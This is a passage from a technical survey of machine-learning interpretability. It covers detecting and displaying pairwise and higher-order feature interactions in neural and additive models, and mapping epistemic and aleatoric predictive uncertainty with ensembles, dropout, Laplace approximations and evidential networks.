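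To test accuracy, Janizek and colleagues simulated an outcome that depended on 20 of the 45 possible pairs of ten features. They removed the interactions that each method ranked highest, retrained the network and measured how quickly its error rose. Integrated Hessians did better than NID. It also did better than the approximate Shapley method according to the paper's main text, but worse according to a figure caption.

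A plot can also show the interaction value for each individual case. One network used 1,235 features, which form about 762,000 pairs, to predict how leukaemia cells respond to two-drug combinations. It had learned a negative interaction between venetoclax and artemisinin. A plot of each sample's interaction value against the activity of a group of cancer genes showed that the interaction tended to be more negative where the genes were more active. A single heatmap for the two drugs would have averaged over that difference.

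### Selecting terms and then retraining

Enouen and Liu (2022), in *Sparse Interaction Additive Networks via Feature Interaction Detection and Sparse Selection*, use an unrestricted network only to choose the terms of an additive one. Even 30 features have 435 pairs, which is a lot of small networks to train. The procedure has four steps:

1. Train an ordinary network on all the features.
2. Score each feature by its effect on that network's output, averaged over held-out cases, and keep the features above a threshold.
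3. Score a pair only if enough of its features passed, and keep the pairs above the threshold. Continue in the same way to groups of three or more if desired.
4. Train a new additive network with one small network for each feature or group that remains.

The scores come from Archipelago, which *How does this interaction affect me?* proposed. For each pair of features, it compares the network's output at the four combinations of case and baseline values. This comparison works for ReLU networks without smoothing. Enouen and Liu rejected Integrated Hessians as unsuitable for ReLU networks, although its replacement of ReLU with SoftPlus was designed for those networks.

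Step 3 is a heredity rule like the one in GAMI-Net, but it is less likely to discard XOR. Enouen and Liu's definition counts any effect of a feature, including one whose direction depends on another feature, so both features of XOR should pass. However, the selection depends on the first network, so if that network missed an interaction or learned a false one, the additive model starts from the wrong list.

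On MIMIC-III, with 30 features, the AUC was 0.848 with curves alone. Adding pairs raised it only slightly, to 0.855, and with groups of three it was 0.856. The unrestricted network scored 0.844, so curves alone were enough to match it. Across seven datasets, the method had an average rank of 3.00 among eight models, compared with 3.71 for NODE-GA2M and 3.86 for the unrestricted network.

### Selecting pairs during training

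Kishimoto and colleagues choose the pairs while the additive model trains, so they don't need the separate network. The user sets the number of terms in advance, for example 500 curves and 500 heatmaps. A gate like those in NODE-GA2M selects each input to a term. The gates narrow to one feature each over the first 4,000 training steps, and training then continues with those choices fixed.

With 500 features, a model with a separate network for each of the 124,750 pairs has 850 million weights, and selecting 500 pairs reduces this to 7.5 million. Kishimoto and colleagues also use pair selection in neural basis models, where one shared network produces a set of basis curves or surfaces and each term is a weighted sum of them. Sharing cuts the weights for all pairs to 25 million, but the shared network must still run once per pair, so a single prediction takes 9.7 billion multiplications. Selecting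 pairs reduces that to 65 million.

The table gives accuracies for three of their six datasets. Fashion-MNIST consists of small grey images of clothing.

| Data | Features | Curves only | 50 curves, 50 pairs | 500 curves, 500 pairs | Ordinary network | XGBoost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fashion-MNIST | 784 | 0.863 | 0.863 | 0.895 | 0.910 | 0.898 |
| Epsilon | 2,000 | 0.895 | 0.877 | 0.893 | 0.897 | 0.884 |
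| guillermo | 4,296 | 0.771 | 0.791 | 0.801 | 0.774 | 0.820 |

On Fashion-MNIST, adding 500 of the roughly 307,000 possible pairs closed about two thirds of the gap between the curves alone and an ordinary network. On Epsilon, pairs did not help, and logistic regression, which has neither curves nor pairs, scored highest, at 0.899.

Choosing features before training worked much less well on the images. When Kishimoto and colleagues picked the 50 pixels that individually carried the most information about the class, a model with only curves reached 57%, compared with 82% for 50 pixels selected during training. Many of the most informative pixels were probably neighbours that repeated each other's information.

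These models solve the computing problem, but 500 curves and 500 heatmaps are still too many to read. Two pixels also make poor axes for a heatmap, and researchers who study image classifiers usually draw other kinds of map. High accuracy doesn't guarantee that a second run would choose the same pairs, because neighbouring pixels are nearly interchangeable. According to Kishimoto and colleagues, the advantages of selection fade below about 100 features.

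### Text: interactions without surfaces

For a language model, the features are the words or sentences of one passage. A word can't be varied along a scale, so researchers either keep it or replace it with a placeholder called a mask. Two words then give four combinations. As with AND and OR, the interaction has the same size in all four, so one number describes it and there is no surface to draw.

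Kang, Butler and colleagues (2025), in *SPEX*, search for these numbers in passages of up to about 1,000 features, and include groups of more than two. They write the model's output as

$$f(m) = \sum_S F(S)\,(-1)^{\text{number of features in } S \text{ with } m_i = 1},$$

where $m_i$ is 0 or 1 depending on whether feature $i$ is masked, and the sum runs over every group $S$. This is the functional ANOVA for features that are masked independently half the time. The coefficient $F(S)$ of the pair is 0.25 for AND and −0.25 for OR, the same values as before.

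A passage of 1,000 words has $2^{1000}$ coefficients, but SPEX relies on nearly all of them being negligible. It uses planned sets of masks that combine the coefficients into a manageable number of sums. Because few coefficients are large, many sums contain only one large coefficient. Shifting the masks flips the sign of that coefficient in a pattern that depends on which words are in its group, so the pattern identifies the group. The masks follow an error-correcting code, a technique for recovering messages from noisy signals, which lets the search tolerate interference from small coefficients. With 100 features, there are 75 million groups of five alone, but SPEX needs only about 20,000 runs of the model to find interactions among up to five features.

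In one test, a model had to answer a question using 128 sentences from Wikipedia. The strongest three-way interaction SPEX found was among the three sentences people had marked as necessary. In another test, GPT-4o mini answered a modified trolley problem in which the trolley is heading away from the five people, and it was wrong 92% of the time. SPEX found a negative interaction among both occurrences of "trolley" and the words "pulling" and "lever", which suggests that the model was responding to the familiar version of the problem.

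*ProxySPEX* (Butler, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) reduces the number of runs about tenfold. It masks words at random, fits boosted trees to the model's outputs, and calculates the coefficients exactly from the trees. About 200 coefficients are enough to match the trees' accuracy. The method works because boosted trees easily find nested interactions, and in language models an interaction among many features usually comes with interactions among subsets of them. In two tasks, over 80% of the groups formed by removing one feature from a strong interaction were also among the strongest. In simulations, the trees did poorly when the strong interactions were not nested, so the saving depends on an assumption similar to heredity.

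Both papers measure fidelity by predicting the model's output for randomly masked passages. These passages are missing about half their words, so the scores mostly reflect the model's behaviour on text that nobody would write. Partial dependence has a similar problem.

The result is a list or graph of strengths for a single passage, and a different passage needs a new search. The word pairs in a short sentence can fit in a grid. For "this movie was not bad", Janizek and colleagues drew a square for each pair and compared two networks. The network that correctly classified the sentence as positive had a positive interaction between "not" and "bad". The other classified it as negative and had mostly negative interactions, such as between "movie" and "bad". Longer passages are harder to display, and Kang and colleagues and Butler and colleagues both call for better ways to visualize interactions.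 *Not All Interpretation Methods Are Created Equal* (2026) adds that the human annotations used to check SPEX are flat sets, which do not show how their members combine, so they can confirm that SPEX found the right sentences but not that it found the right interaction.

### Borrowing pairs from a foundation model

The same search can supply heatmaps for tabular data, where the features do have scales. In *Selecting Feature Interactions for Generalized Additive Models by Distilling Foundation Models*, Jia, Singh and colleagues (2026) start with TabPFN, an existing network trained on many artificial tables that can make predictions for a new table without further training. Their method, TabDistill, runs SPEX on TabPFN's prediction for each case, counts how often each interaction appears, and gives the most frequent ones to an additive model made of boosted trees.

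Jia and colleagues tested TabDistill on 35 regression and 44 classification datasets against FAST, a standard method that adds pairs according to how much they reduce the remaining errors. The table shows average ranks (1 is best) among nine methods, seven of which were versions of TabDistill.

| Interaction terms allowed | TabDistill, regression error | FAST, regression error | TabDistill, AUC | FAST, AUC |
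|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.82 | 3.56 | 2.80 | 4.05 |
| 3 | 3.26 | 4.79 | 3.25 | 4.66 |
| 6 | 3.27 | 4.68 | 4.00 | 3.66 |
| 8 | 4.23 | 4.91 | 3.59 | 3.77 |

TabDistill helped most when the model could have only a few terms, which is also when a person can read them all. The comparison slightly favours TabDistill, because its terms can include three features while FAST's include only two. On data for 1,538 used Fiat cars, TabDistill chose a term for longitude, latitude and model type. One can plot this term as a separate map for each model type, but a heatmap could not show a term with three numerical features.

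TabDistill's selection was fairly stable. With 200 samples instead of 500, it kept 82% of its eight interactions, while FAST kept 55%. However, every dataset had fewer than ten features and so at most 36 pairs, few enough to compute them all. The approach has not yet been shown to work with hundreds of features, where it would be most useful. Jia and colleagues warn that the search takes a lot of computation on large datasets and that any false interactions in the foundation model can pass into the additive model.

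### Overviews and dashboards

A reader needs a way to use the pairs' scores to choose which surfaces to view. In *Visualizing Variable Importance and Variable Interaction Effects in Machine Learning Models*, Inglis, Parnell and Hurley (2021) draw a matrix with one row and one column per feature. The diagonal shows each feature's importance in green, and the other cells show the strength of each pair's interaction in purple. An algorithm reorders the features so that interacting features are close together and the most important are at the top left. A matrix for 100 features has 10,000 small cells, which fit on a screen.

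The same scores can form a network diagram, with a dot for each feature and a thicker line for a stronger interaction. Hiding the weak lines leaves the pairs worth examining. Inglis and colleagues then lay out the partial dependence surfaces of those pairs in a zigzag where neighbouring plots share an axis.

Their examples show why the surfaces are still necessary. A random forest predicted the number of new students at 777 US colleges, and the matrix showed strong interactions among three features: applications received, applicants accepted and full-time undergraduates. But the three were highly correlated in scatterplots, and their partial dependence surfaces were nearly flat, tilted planes. Inglis and colleagues concluded that the interactions were probably spurious. In a model of cervical cancer risk, the number of sexual partners and the number of past sexually transmitted diseases also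 had a fairly high interaction score, but their surface was flat.

These scores were versions of the H-statistic. Inglis and colleagues leave out its denominator so that trivial interactions do not score highly, but this does not remove errors caused by correlation. They therefore place scatterplots of the data beside the surfaces and blank out the area beyond the outermost data points.

*Visualizing Pairwise Feature Interactions in Neural Additive Models* (Steinparz, Hinterreiter and Streit, 2023) presents an interactive dashboard for networks that have a term for every pair of features. With $n$ features there are $n + n(n-1)/2$ plots for each class the network can predict, so even a dataset of three iris species and four measurements produces 30. The dashboard has a column for each species, with line plots for single features and heatmaps for pairs. In the heatmaps, black means the term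 counts against the species, the species' own colour means it counts in favour, and dots mark the flowers in the dataset. A bar chart above each column shows a score for each plot, and users drag across the bars to select which plots to display.

Steinparz and colleagues suggest three scores: the loss of accuracy when the inputs to one term are shuffled, the range of the term's output, and its variance. These scores can rank pairs differently. For example, a heatmap with one extreme corner has a large range even if no flowers fall there, but its variance over the real flowers may be small. Main effects left in a pair's heatmap can also raise all three scores, so it is safer to purify the terms before scoring them.

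The dashboard shows only one trained network. Steinparz and colleagues note that training the network again from another random start could produce different plots. For curves, they suggest drawing one line per network, as Agarwal and colleagues did, but they leave open how to show this variation in a heatmap.

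## Predictive uncertainty as a function of the input

A heatmap of a network's output doesn't show which predictions are reliable, so a reader needs a second map of each prediction's uncertainty. Its colour can represent epistemic uncertainty, which the bands described earlier show, or aleatoric uncertainty, which is noise in the outcome. Aleatoric uncertainty remains however many records the network learns from, because two patients with the same age, blood pressure and P/F ratio can fare differently. A hospital can reduce epistemic uncertainty by collecting records of the kinds of patient it lacks, but it would have to measure something new about each patient to reduce aleatoric uncertainty.

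### Splitting the variance

Suppose $M$ networks each predict a mean $\mu_m(x)$ and a noise variance $\sigma_m^2(x)$ for an input $x$. To combine them into one forecast, pick a network at random and draw an outcome $y$ from its prediction. For network $m$, the average of $y^2$ is $\sigma_m^2 + \mu_m^2$. Averaging this over the networks and subtracting the square of the overall mean $\bar\mu$ gives the total variance:

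$$\text{Var}(y) = \frac{1}{M}\sum_m \big(\sigma_m^2 + \mu_m^2\big) - \bar\mu^2 = \underbrace{\frac{1}{M}\sum_m \sigma_m^2}_{\text{aleatoric}} + \underbrace{\frac{1}{M}\sum_m (\mu_m - \bar\mu)^2}_{\text{epistemic}}.$$

In an invented example, five networks predict that a patient will spend 2, 2, 3, 3 and 5 days in intensive care, each with a noise variance of 0.5. The mean is 3 and the squared deviations are 1, 1, 0, 0 and 4, so the epistemic variance is 6/5 = 1.2 and the total variance is 1.7. If more data led all five networks to predict 3 days, only the noise variance of 0.5 would remain.

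For a yes-or-no outcome, a network that predicts probability $p_m$ has a noise variance of $p_m(1-p_m)$, and the total variance is $\bar p(1-\bar p)$, where $\bar p$ is the networks' average prediction. If every network predicts 50%, or if half predict 0% and half predict 100%, the average is 50% and the total variance is 0.25. That variance is all aleatoric in the first case and all epistemic in the second, but a map of the average probability looks the same in both.

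### Four ways to compute the map

An uncertainty heatmap over two inputs shows a variance computed at every cell of a grid, with any other features fixed at chosen values. The same variance can also be drawn as a band around a single curve. Tools such as *ScatterUQ* (Li, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2023) instead draw uncertainty on a projection of many inputs. The main methods differ in how they obtain the variance.

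For an ensemble of $M$ deep networks (a deep ensemble), with $y_m(x)$ as the output of network $m$, the epistemic variance in each cell is

$$s^2(x) = \frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M}\big(y_m(x) - \bar y(x)\big)^2.$$

With ten networks and a 50 by 50 grid, this takes 25,000 evaluations, but training ten networks instead of one usually adds more computation.

Dropout sampling avoids the extra training by training one network with dropout, which randomly switches off units, and leaving dropout on afterwards. Each evaluation replaces a weight matrix $W$ by $W\,\text{diag}(\epsilon)$, where each $\epsilon_i$ is 0 with probability $p$ and 1 otherwise. Every draw of $\epsilon$ gives a slightly different network. Bley, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2024) point out in *Explaining Predictive Uncertainty by Exposing Second-Order Effects* that the variance of these networks' outputs follows the same formula as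 for an ensemble.

The linearised Laplace approximation also needs only one trained network, with weights $\hat\theta$. It treats the posterior over the weights as a bell-shaped (Gaussian) distribution centred on $\hat\theta$, and treats the output as a linear function of the weights near that point. If $g(x)$ is the gradient of the output with respect to the weights, the variance of an outcome at $x$ is

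$$\sigma_o^2 + g(x)^\top \Sigma\, g(x), \qquad \Sigma = \Big[\frac{1}{\sigma_o^2}\sum_n g(x_n)g(x_n)^\top + \text{diag}\big(1/\sigma_i^2\big)\Big]^{-1}.$$

The noise variance $\sigma_o^2$ is the aleatoric part, and the other term is epistemic. The sum runs over the training cases, and $\sigma_i^2$ is the prior variance of weight $i$. For example, the model $f(x) = \theta x$ has one weight, and its gradient with respect to that weight is $x$. With training cases at $x=1$ and $x=2$ and all variances set to 1, $\Sigma$ is $1/(1+4+1) = 1/6$, so the epistemic variance is $x^2/6$. It is 0.17 at $x=1$, 1.5 at $x=3$ and 16.7 at $x=10$. It is zero at $x=0$, even though there is no training case there, because every line the model can fit passes through the origin. A map of epistemic variance therefore depends on the form of the model as well as the location of the data.

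Evidential learning trains one network to output its own epistemic uncertainty. For a classifier with $K$ classes, Jeong, Kaplan and colleagues (2026), in *Visualizing Uncertainty*, use a network whose outputs are non-negative amounts of evidence $e_k$, one per class. These define a Dirichlet distribution, which is a distribution over lists of class probabilities:

$$\alpha_k = e_k + 1, \qquad S = \sum_k \alpha_k, \qquad p_k = \frac{\alpha_k}{S}, \qquad b_k = \frac{e_k}{S}, \qquad u = \frac{K}{S}.$$

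Here $p_k$ is the predicted probability of class $k$, $b_k$ is the belief assigned to that class, and $u$, called vacuity, is the share of belief left unassigned. With three classes and no evidence, each probability is 1/3 and the vacuity is 1. With 10 units of evidence for each class, the probabilities are still 1/3, but the vacuity is 3/33, or 0.09. The variance split applies here too, so the epistemic share of the variance is $1/(S+1)$, which is 1/4 without evidence and 1/34 with 10 units per class. The heatmap needs one evaluation per cell.

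### Tests with a known answer

On real data nobody knows the correct uncertainty, so researchers test these maps on small artificial problems where the right picture is obvious. Uncertainty should rise in a gap between two clusters of data and far from all data. The two-moons dataset has two interlocking crescents of points, one per class, with a curved boundary between them and a large empty area around them. The table lists each method's results.

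| Method | Gap between clusters | Far from all data | Two moons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary single network | Fails | Fails | Fails |
| Deep ensemble | Not tested | Not tested | Confident far from the data |
| Dropout sampling | Fails | Not tested | Confident far from the data |
| Independent Gaussian weights | Fails | Not tested | Not tested |
| Laplace approximation | Passes in small networks | Confidence has a ceiling | Not tested |
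| Distance-aware network | Not tested | Not tested | Passes |
| Hyperspherical confidence mapping | Not tested | Passes with one input | Marks only the class boundary |

### The gap between two clusters

Foong, Li and colleagues (2019), in *'In-Between' Uncertainty in Bayesian Neural Networks*, trained networks with 50 hidden units on a noisy sine wave observed at two separate clusters of inputs. For reference they used Hamiltonian Monte Carlo, a slow sampling method that comes close to the exact posterior. Its uncertainty band was narrow at the clusters and wide between them, as was the band from the linearised Laplace approximation. Mean-field variational inference, a popular method that gives every weight its own independent Gaussian distribution, produced a band about as narrow between the clusters as at them.

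A follow-up paper, *On the Expressiveness of Approximate Inference in Bayesian Neural Networks* (Foong, Burt and colleagues, 2019), plotted the two-input version, colouring each point of the plane by the standard deviation of the output. The standard deviation rose clearly between the clusters with the reference methods, but did not rise there with dropout or independent Gaussian weights.

For networks with one hidden layer, they proved that dropout cannot do better. If dropout leaves the inputs alone, each hidden unit computes a fixed linear function $a_i(x)$ followed by a ReLU, and only the output weights $w_i$ vary. Those weights vary independently, so their variances add up:

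$$\text{Var}[f(x)] = \sum_i \text{Var}(w_i)\,\text{ReLU}\big(a_i(x)\big)^2 + \text{Var}(b).$$

Each term is zero on one side of a line and rises as a parabola on the other. No term ever curves downward, so their sum doesn't either. Along a straight line between two clusters, the variance therefore can't exceed the larger of its values at the two ends. If uncertainty on the map is low at both clusters, it must also be low everywhere between them, whatever the training method or the data.

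The problem comes from treating the weights as independent. For a network's predictions to vary in the gap and still fit the data on both sides, a change in one weight has to offset a change in another. The Laplace approximation allows this because $\Sigma$ includes the covariances between weights.

Foong and colleagues also proved that with two hidden layers, both methods can represent any continuous pattern of uncertainty as closely as desired. Yet when they trained deeper networks in the usual way, the uncertainty between the clusters was still often too small by a factor of about ten. When they started training the independent-weights version from settings that already gave the correct rise in uncertainty between the clusters, training removed that rise. The training objective must therefore be at least partly responsible for the failure.

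The failure had practical consequences on a dataset about ship engines, with 14 inputs and 11,934 cases. Each run started with five random cases and added 50 more, one at a time, each time choosing the case where the method's variance was highest. Compared with choosing cases at random, this lowered the test error from 0.12 to 0.04 with the reference method for one hidden layer, but raised it from 0.22 to 0.69 with dropout and from 0.15 to 0.94 with independent weights. Selection with independent weights missed many of the clusters entirely, including all those nearest the centre of the data. Someone using such a map to decide which patients to study next would have done better to choose them at random.

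The linearised Laplace approximation passed a related test on standard regression datasets. Foong and colleagues removed the middle third of the cases along one feature and tested the networks on them. On two datasets, the ordinary network and the one with independent weights failed catastrophically, while linearised Laplace did not. But the Laplace networks were small and used smooth tanh units, because ReLU units had caused problems. The method also has to invert a matrix with one row per weight, so ten times as many weights require about a thousand times as much computation. Neither paper ran the gap test on ensembles or evidential networks.

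### Points far from all data

Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018), in *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data*, proved that a ReLU classifier assigns one class a probability close to 1 when its input moves far enough in nearly any direction. A ReLU network divides the input space into finitely many regions and is linear within each one. An input multiplied by ever larger numbers eventually enters one region and stays there. The gap between the largest class score and the others then grows in proportion to the distance, so the probability of one class approaches 1. For example, where a two-class network's score is 2, the predicted probability is 88%. At twice the distance the score is 4 and the probability is 98%, and where the score reaches 20, the probability is within about two in a billion of 1. Dividing all scores by a constant, a common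 correction for overconfidence, only increases the distance at which this happens.

The theorem requires inputs that can grow without limit. Pixel values are bounded, as Hein and colleagues note, and so are age and blood pressure. The practical lesson for a heatmap is that, beyond the data, the colours will tend to show more certainty toward the edges of the plot.

Kristiadi, Hein and Hennig (2020), in *Being Bayesian, Even Just a Bit, Fixes Overconfidence in ReLU Networks*, showed that a Laplace approximation limits this effect in two-class networks, even when it covers only the last layer. It replaces the score $f(x)$ with

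$$z(x) = \frac{f(x)}{\sqrt{1 + \tfrac{\pi}{8}\,v(x)}},$$

where $v(x)$ is the variance of the score. Far away, $f$ grows in proportion to the distance and $v$ in proportion to its square, so the ratio levels off. The decision boundary stays exactly where it was.

"Fixes" is a strong word, because the ceiling on confidence may be high. If the score is $x$ and its variance is $x^2/6$, as in the one-weight example, $z$ levels off at 3.9, which corresponds to 98% confidence. A larger prior variance lowers the ceiling, but Kristiadi and colleagues point out that it also lowers confidence near the training data, where high confidence may be justified.

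Other researchers change the network instead. *Preventing Arbitrarily High Confidence on Far-Away Data in Point-Estimated Discriminative Neural Networks* (2023) adds an extra class whose score depends on the squares of the last hidden layer's values. Far from the data, this score outgrows the ordinary scores, which grow linearly.

### Two moons

Liu, Padhy and colleagues (2022), in *A Simple Approach to Improve Single-Model Deep Uncertainty via Distance-Awareness*, trained 12-layer networks on the two moons dataset with 500 points per class, and held a third group of points, off to one side, out of training. An ensemble of ten networks and a dropout network with ten samples were uncertain only in a strip along the class boundary. Both assigned the third group to one of the two classes with high confidence.

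Their alternative, SNGP, changes a single network in two ways. It limits the size of the hidden layers' weights so that inputs far apart stay far apart inside the network. It also replaces the output layer with an approximate Gaussian process, a statistical model whose uncertainty grows with distance from the training cases. The resulting map showed high uncertainty everywhere away from the crescents and closely resembled that of an exact Gaussian process. With the new output layer alone, the uncertainty still depended mostly on the distance to the class boundary, probably because the hidden layers could still discard information that did not help separate the classes.

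These maps show $\bar p(1-\bar p)$, the total variance, so they do not show whether ensemble members disagree far from the data. Two ReLU networks might give scores (log-odds) of 10 and 20 at a distant point. Both probabilities are nearly 1, so a map of probabilities shows almost no uncertainty, but the variance of the scores is 25. An ensemble that fails in the published picture could therefore look much better on the log-odds scale. But if all the members' scores grew at the same rate, neither map would show anything wrong.

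Hyperspherical confidence mapping, a 2026 method, takes a different approach. In *Uncertainty Estimation via Hyperspherical Confidence Mapping* (Choi, Kim and colleagues, 2026), the network outputs a magnitude $\hat R$ and a direction $\hat d$, whose product is the prediction. The correct direction always has length 1, so the uncertainty score is the deviation from that length:

$$u(x) = \hat R\,\big|\,\|\hat d\| - 1\,\big|.$$

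In a two-class problem, the targets are (1, 0) and (0, 1). A network that minimizes squared error outputs their average, (0.5, 0.5), where the classes are equally likely. This output has length 0.71, so the score is 0.29 when $\hat R = 1$. On two moons, the points with scores above 0.15 lay along the class boundary, as expected. Choi and colleagues plotted only points from the two crescents, so the result shows that the method finds ambiguous cases but not how it scores points in the empty area. In a separate test with one input, the band did widen outside the training range. They don't try to separate epistemic from aleatoric uncertainty, so a high score does not show whether more data would help.

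### From toy pictures to larger networks

SNGP and ensembles differed sharply on two moons but only slightly on photographs. When Liu and colleagues used confidence to detect unfamiliar images, SNGP did better than most other single networks but was only competitive with ensembles and dropout. They recommend ensembling SNGP networks, since ensembling and distance-awareness correct different problems.

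Choi and colleagues tested their method on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes. Its AUC was 0.82 for detecting images from similar datasets and 0.86 for detecting images from very different ones, compared with 0.89 and 0.91 for ensembles. Training on blends of images from different classes raised the method's scores to 0.88 and 0.90, slightly below those of the ensembles, which required much more computation.

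The method did better at predicting the size of errors. Choi and colleagues estimated distances from photographs with varying amounts of added noise, and used optical measurements to estimate the shapes of holes etched in semiconductor wafers. The table shows the correlation between each method's uncertainty and its error.

| Method | Distances in photographs | Wafer holes |
|---|---|---|
| Evidential learning | 0.11 | −0.25 |
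| Dropout sampling | 0.19 | −0.08 |
| Deep ensemble | 0.24 | 0.32 |
| Hyperspherical confidence mapping | 0.49 | 0.84 |

However, its errors were about 20% larger than the ensemble's on the photographs and 15% larger on the wafers. A method with larger but clearly marked errors is useful for deciding which wafers a person should inspect, but less useful if every prediction will be used.

None of these tests used the largest current models. The CIFAR-10 network was a ResNet-18, which is small by 2026 standards. Choi and colleagues leave larger and multimodal models to future work, and warn that the need for some retraining may rule out language models with frozen weights. The toy tests are therefore most useful for finding methods that give the wrong picture even with two inputs. A correct picture in these tests is little evidence that a method will work on a model with thousands of inputs.

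### What evidential networks measure

A more basic criticism of evidential learning is that its epistemic uncertainty may not measure a lack of data. *Pitfalls of Epistemic Uncertainty Quantification through Loss Minimisation* (Bengs, Hüllermeier and Waegeman, 2022) argues that the training losses give a network no incentive to report this uncertainty faithfully. An ordinary classifier predicts probabilities, which can be checked on average against observed outcomes. An evidential network predicts a distribution over probabilities, but the data contain only outcomes, not the probabilities needed to check that distribution. *On Second-Order Scoring Rules for Epistemic Uncertainty Quantification* (2023) concludes that no loss seems to reward faithful predictions of this distribution, and that learning it requires a Bayesian prior.

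Shen, Ryu and colleagues (2024), in *Are Uncertainty Quantification Capabilities of Evidential Deep Learning a Mirage?*, worked out what the networks learn instead. They showed that several well-known methods minimize essentially the same loss. For a case with true class $y$, it is

$$E\Big[\log\frac{1}{\pi_y}\Big] + \lambda\, \text{KL}\big(\text{Dir}(\alpha)\,\|\,\text{Dir}(1,\dots,1)\big),$$

where $\pi$ is a list of class probabilities drawn from the network's Dirichlet distribution. The first term rewards evidence for the correct class. The second measures how far that distribution is from the one with no evidence, and so pulls the evidence toward zero. For a flexible network with unlimited data, their theorem gives the best possible output at each input. If $\eta_k(x)$ is the true probability of class $k$, it is

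$$\alpha_k(x) = 1 + \frac{\eta_k(x)}{\lambda}, \qquad \text{so} \qquad S = K + \frac{1}{\lambda}.$$

The true probabilities add up to 1, so $S$ is the same at every input. With two classes and $\lambda = 0.1$, $S$ is 12 and the vacuity is 2/12, or 0.17, for both common and rare patients, however many more records arrive. Setting $\lambda$ to 0.01 lowers the vacuity to 0.02. The analyst's choice of $\lambda$ therefore determines a quantity that should describe how much the network has learned.

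Evidential networks still often detect unfamiliar inputs well. Shen and colleagues argue that this is what the methods really do, and that they do it well despite poor uncertainty estimates. Some versions are explicitly trained to output little evidence for artificial unfamiliar inputs. To improve the uncertainty estimates, Shen and colleagues train several models on resampled data and then train one evidential network to reproduce their spread. This restores a link to the data but loses much of the computational saving that made evidential learning attractive.

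Defenders of evidential learning mostly accept the theoretical objection to it. *An Epistemic Position-Based Click Model* (2026), which uses the method to model clicks on search results, acknowledges that its training does not, in principle, lead to the correct distribution. It cites the view that the method is a useful heuristic, and relies on early stopping and a term that rewards spread-out distributions. According to Shen and colleagues' analysis, such a term sets the level of uncertainty by hand. *Generalized Regularized Evidential Deep Learning Models* (2025) fixes a different problem, that a network learns nothing from cases where its evidence is zero, so it does not answer the main objection.

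In *Is Epistemic Uncertainty Faithfully Represented by Evidential Deep Learning Methods?*, Jürgens, Meinert and colleagues (2024) describe these measures as relative rather than absolute, which is the most defensible reading. A reader of an evidential heatmap may have some reason to think the brighter of two regions is less familiar to the network, but a hospital cannot use the number attached to the colour to work out how many more patients it needs.

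### Tracing uncertainty to the inputs

A map over two inputs shows where a prediction is uncertain. With many inputs, one may instead want to know which features make a particular prediction uncertain. Bley and colleagues found that ordinary explanation methods are poorly suited to this task, because the variance of an ensemble depends on products of features even when the networks contain no interactions.

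Linear networks make the reason clear. If network $m$ outputs $\sum_i w_{mi}x_i$, the variance across the ensemble is

$$s^2(x) = \sum_{i,j} \text{Cov}(w_i, w_j)\, x_i x_j.$$

In the earlier example, a hospital measures blood pressure with both a cuff and an arterial line. Because the two readings always agree in the hospital's data, three networks could each divide the effect differently between the readings. The table gives the networks' outputs for readings in standard deviations above or below average.

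| | Cuff weight | Arterial weight | Output when the readings are 1 and 1 | Output when they are 1 and −1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Network A | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Network B | 0 | 1 | 1 | −1 |
| Network C | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 | 0 |
| Variance | 1/6 | 1/6 | 0 | 2/3 |

The covariance of the two weights is −1/6. The variance is zero when the readings agree, because the products cancel, and 2/3 when they conflict, because the products add up. All three networks are additive, but their uncertainty has a strong pairwise interaction that no pair of curves could display.

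For general networks, Bley and colleagues first explain each ensemble member's output with any method that assigns a score to each feature, then compute the covariance of these scores across the ensemble. This gives a table with an entry for every pair of features. If each member's scores add up to its output, the entries add up to $s^2$. A positive entry means that the two features raise the uncertainty together, and a negative entry means that they partly cancel. For display, one can keep only the diagonal, which has one entry per feature, or divide each pair's entry equally between its two features.

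They tested the method on seven regression datasets with ensembles of ten networks. They replaced features one by one with plausible values, starting with the feature an explanation ranked highest, and recorded how quickly the variance fell. The scores below are areas under the resulting curves, averaged over the datasets, so lower is better. Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) passes an output back through the layers to the inputs.

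| Explanation | Ensembles | Dropout |
|---|---|---|
| Covariance of LRP scores, diagonal only | 0.269 | 0.354 |
| Covariance of LRP scores, pairs divided equally | 0.284 | 0.382 |
| LRP applied directly to the variance | 0.288 | 0.398 |
| Sampled Shapley values | 0.303 | 0.438 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.333 | 0.422 |
| Sensitivity analysis | 0.482 | 0.510 |

The best version leaves out the interactions and improves on direct LRP by only about 7% for ensembles. Bley and colleagues suggest that interactions hold only near the original case and so become unreliable once several features have changed. That is plausible, but then the experiment supports the covariance calculation more than it supports reading the pairs. The blood-pressure example also shows a risk in using the diagonal alone. When both readings are 1, each feature gets a score of 1/6 although the prediction has no uncertainty.

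Bley and colleagues trained five networks to classify faces as male or female after removing every photograph with eyeglasses. On new photographs with eyeglasses, the explanation attributed much of the uncertainty to the glasses. After they trained the networks further on the removed photographs, the share attributed to glasses fell and accuracy rose from 97.9% to 98.2%. A test with hats gave similar results. The sample is favourable because they examined the 100 images whose uncertainty had fallen most. Still, the method correctly identified the cause of the uncertainty, which was known in advance.

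Pairs were more informative in forecasts of German electricity prices. During a storm in February 2020, ten networks disagreed most when wind and solar production was high, especially at night. Around midnight, the strongest interactions were between high renewable production and low demand. Bley and colleagues therefore examined the difference between demand and renewable production, and found that over the whole month, uncertainty was high when this difference was low. They interpret the disagreement as a measure of price volatility, but an ensemble's disagreement reflects epistemic uncertainty rather than aleatoric uncertainty such as volatility. The networks may have disagreed partly because the single year of training data contained few such storms.

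### Missing and conflicting evidence in images

Jeong and colleagues draw two uncertainty maps for a photograph, one for missing evidence and one for conflicting evidence. An evidential network first gives the beliefs $b_k$ for the whole image. A saliency method then produces a map $A_k$ for each class, scaled from 0 to 1, of the pixels that matter for that class. The map of missing evidence is

$$u(\text{pixel}) = 1 - \sum_k b_k\, A_k(\text{pixel}).$$

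The map of conflicting evidence covers every pair of classes with beliefs above 0.1. It is bright at pixels that matter strongly and about equally for both classes in a pair.

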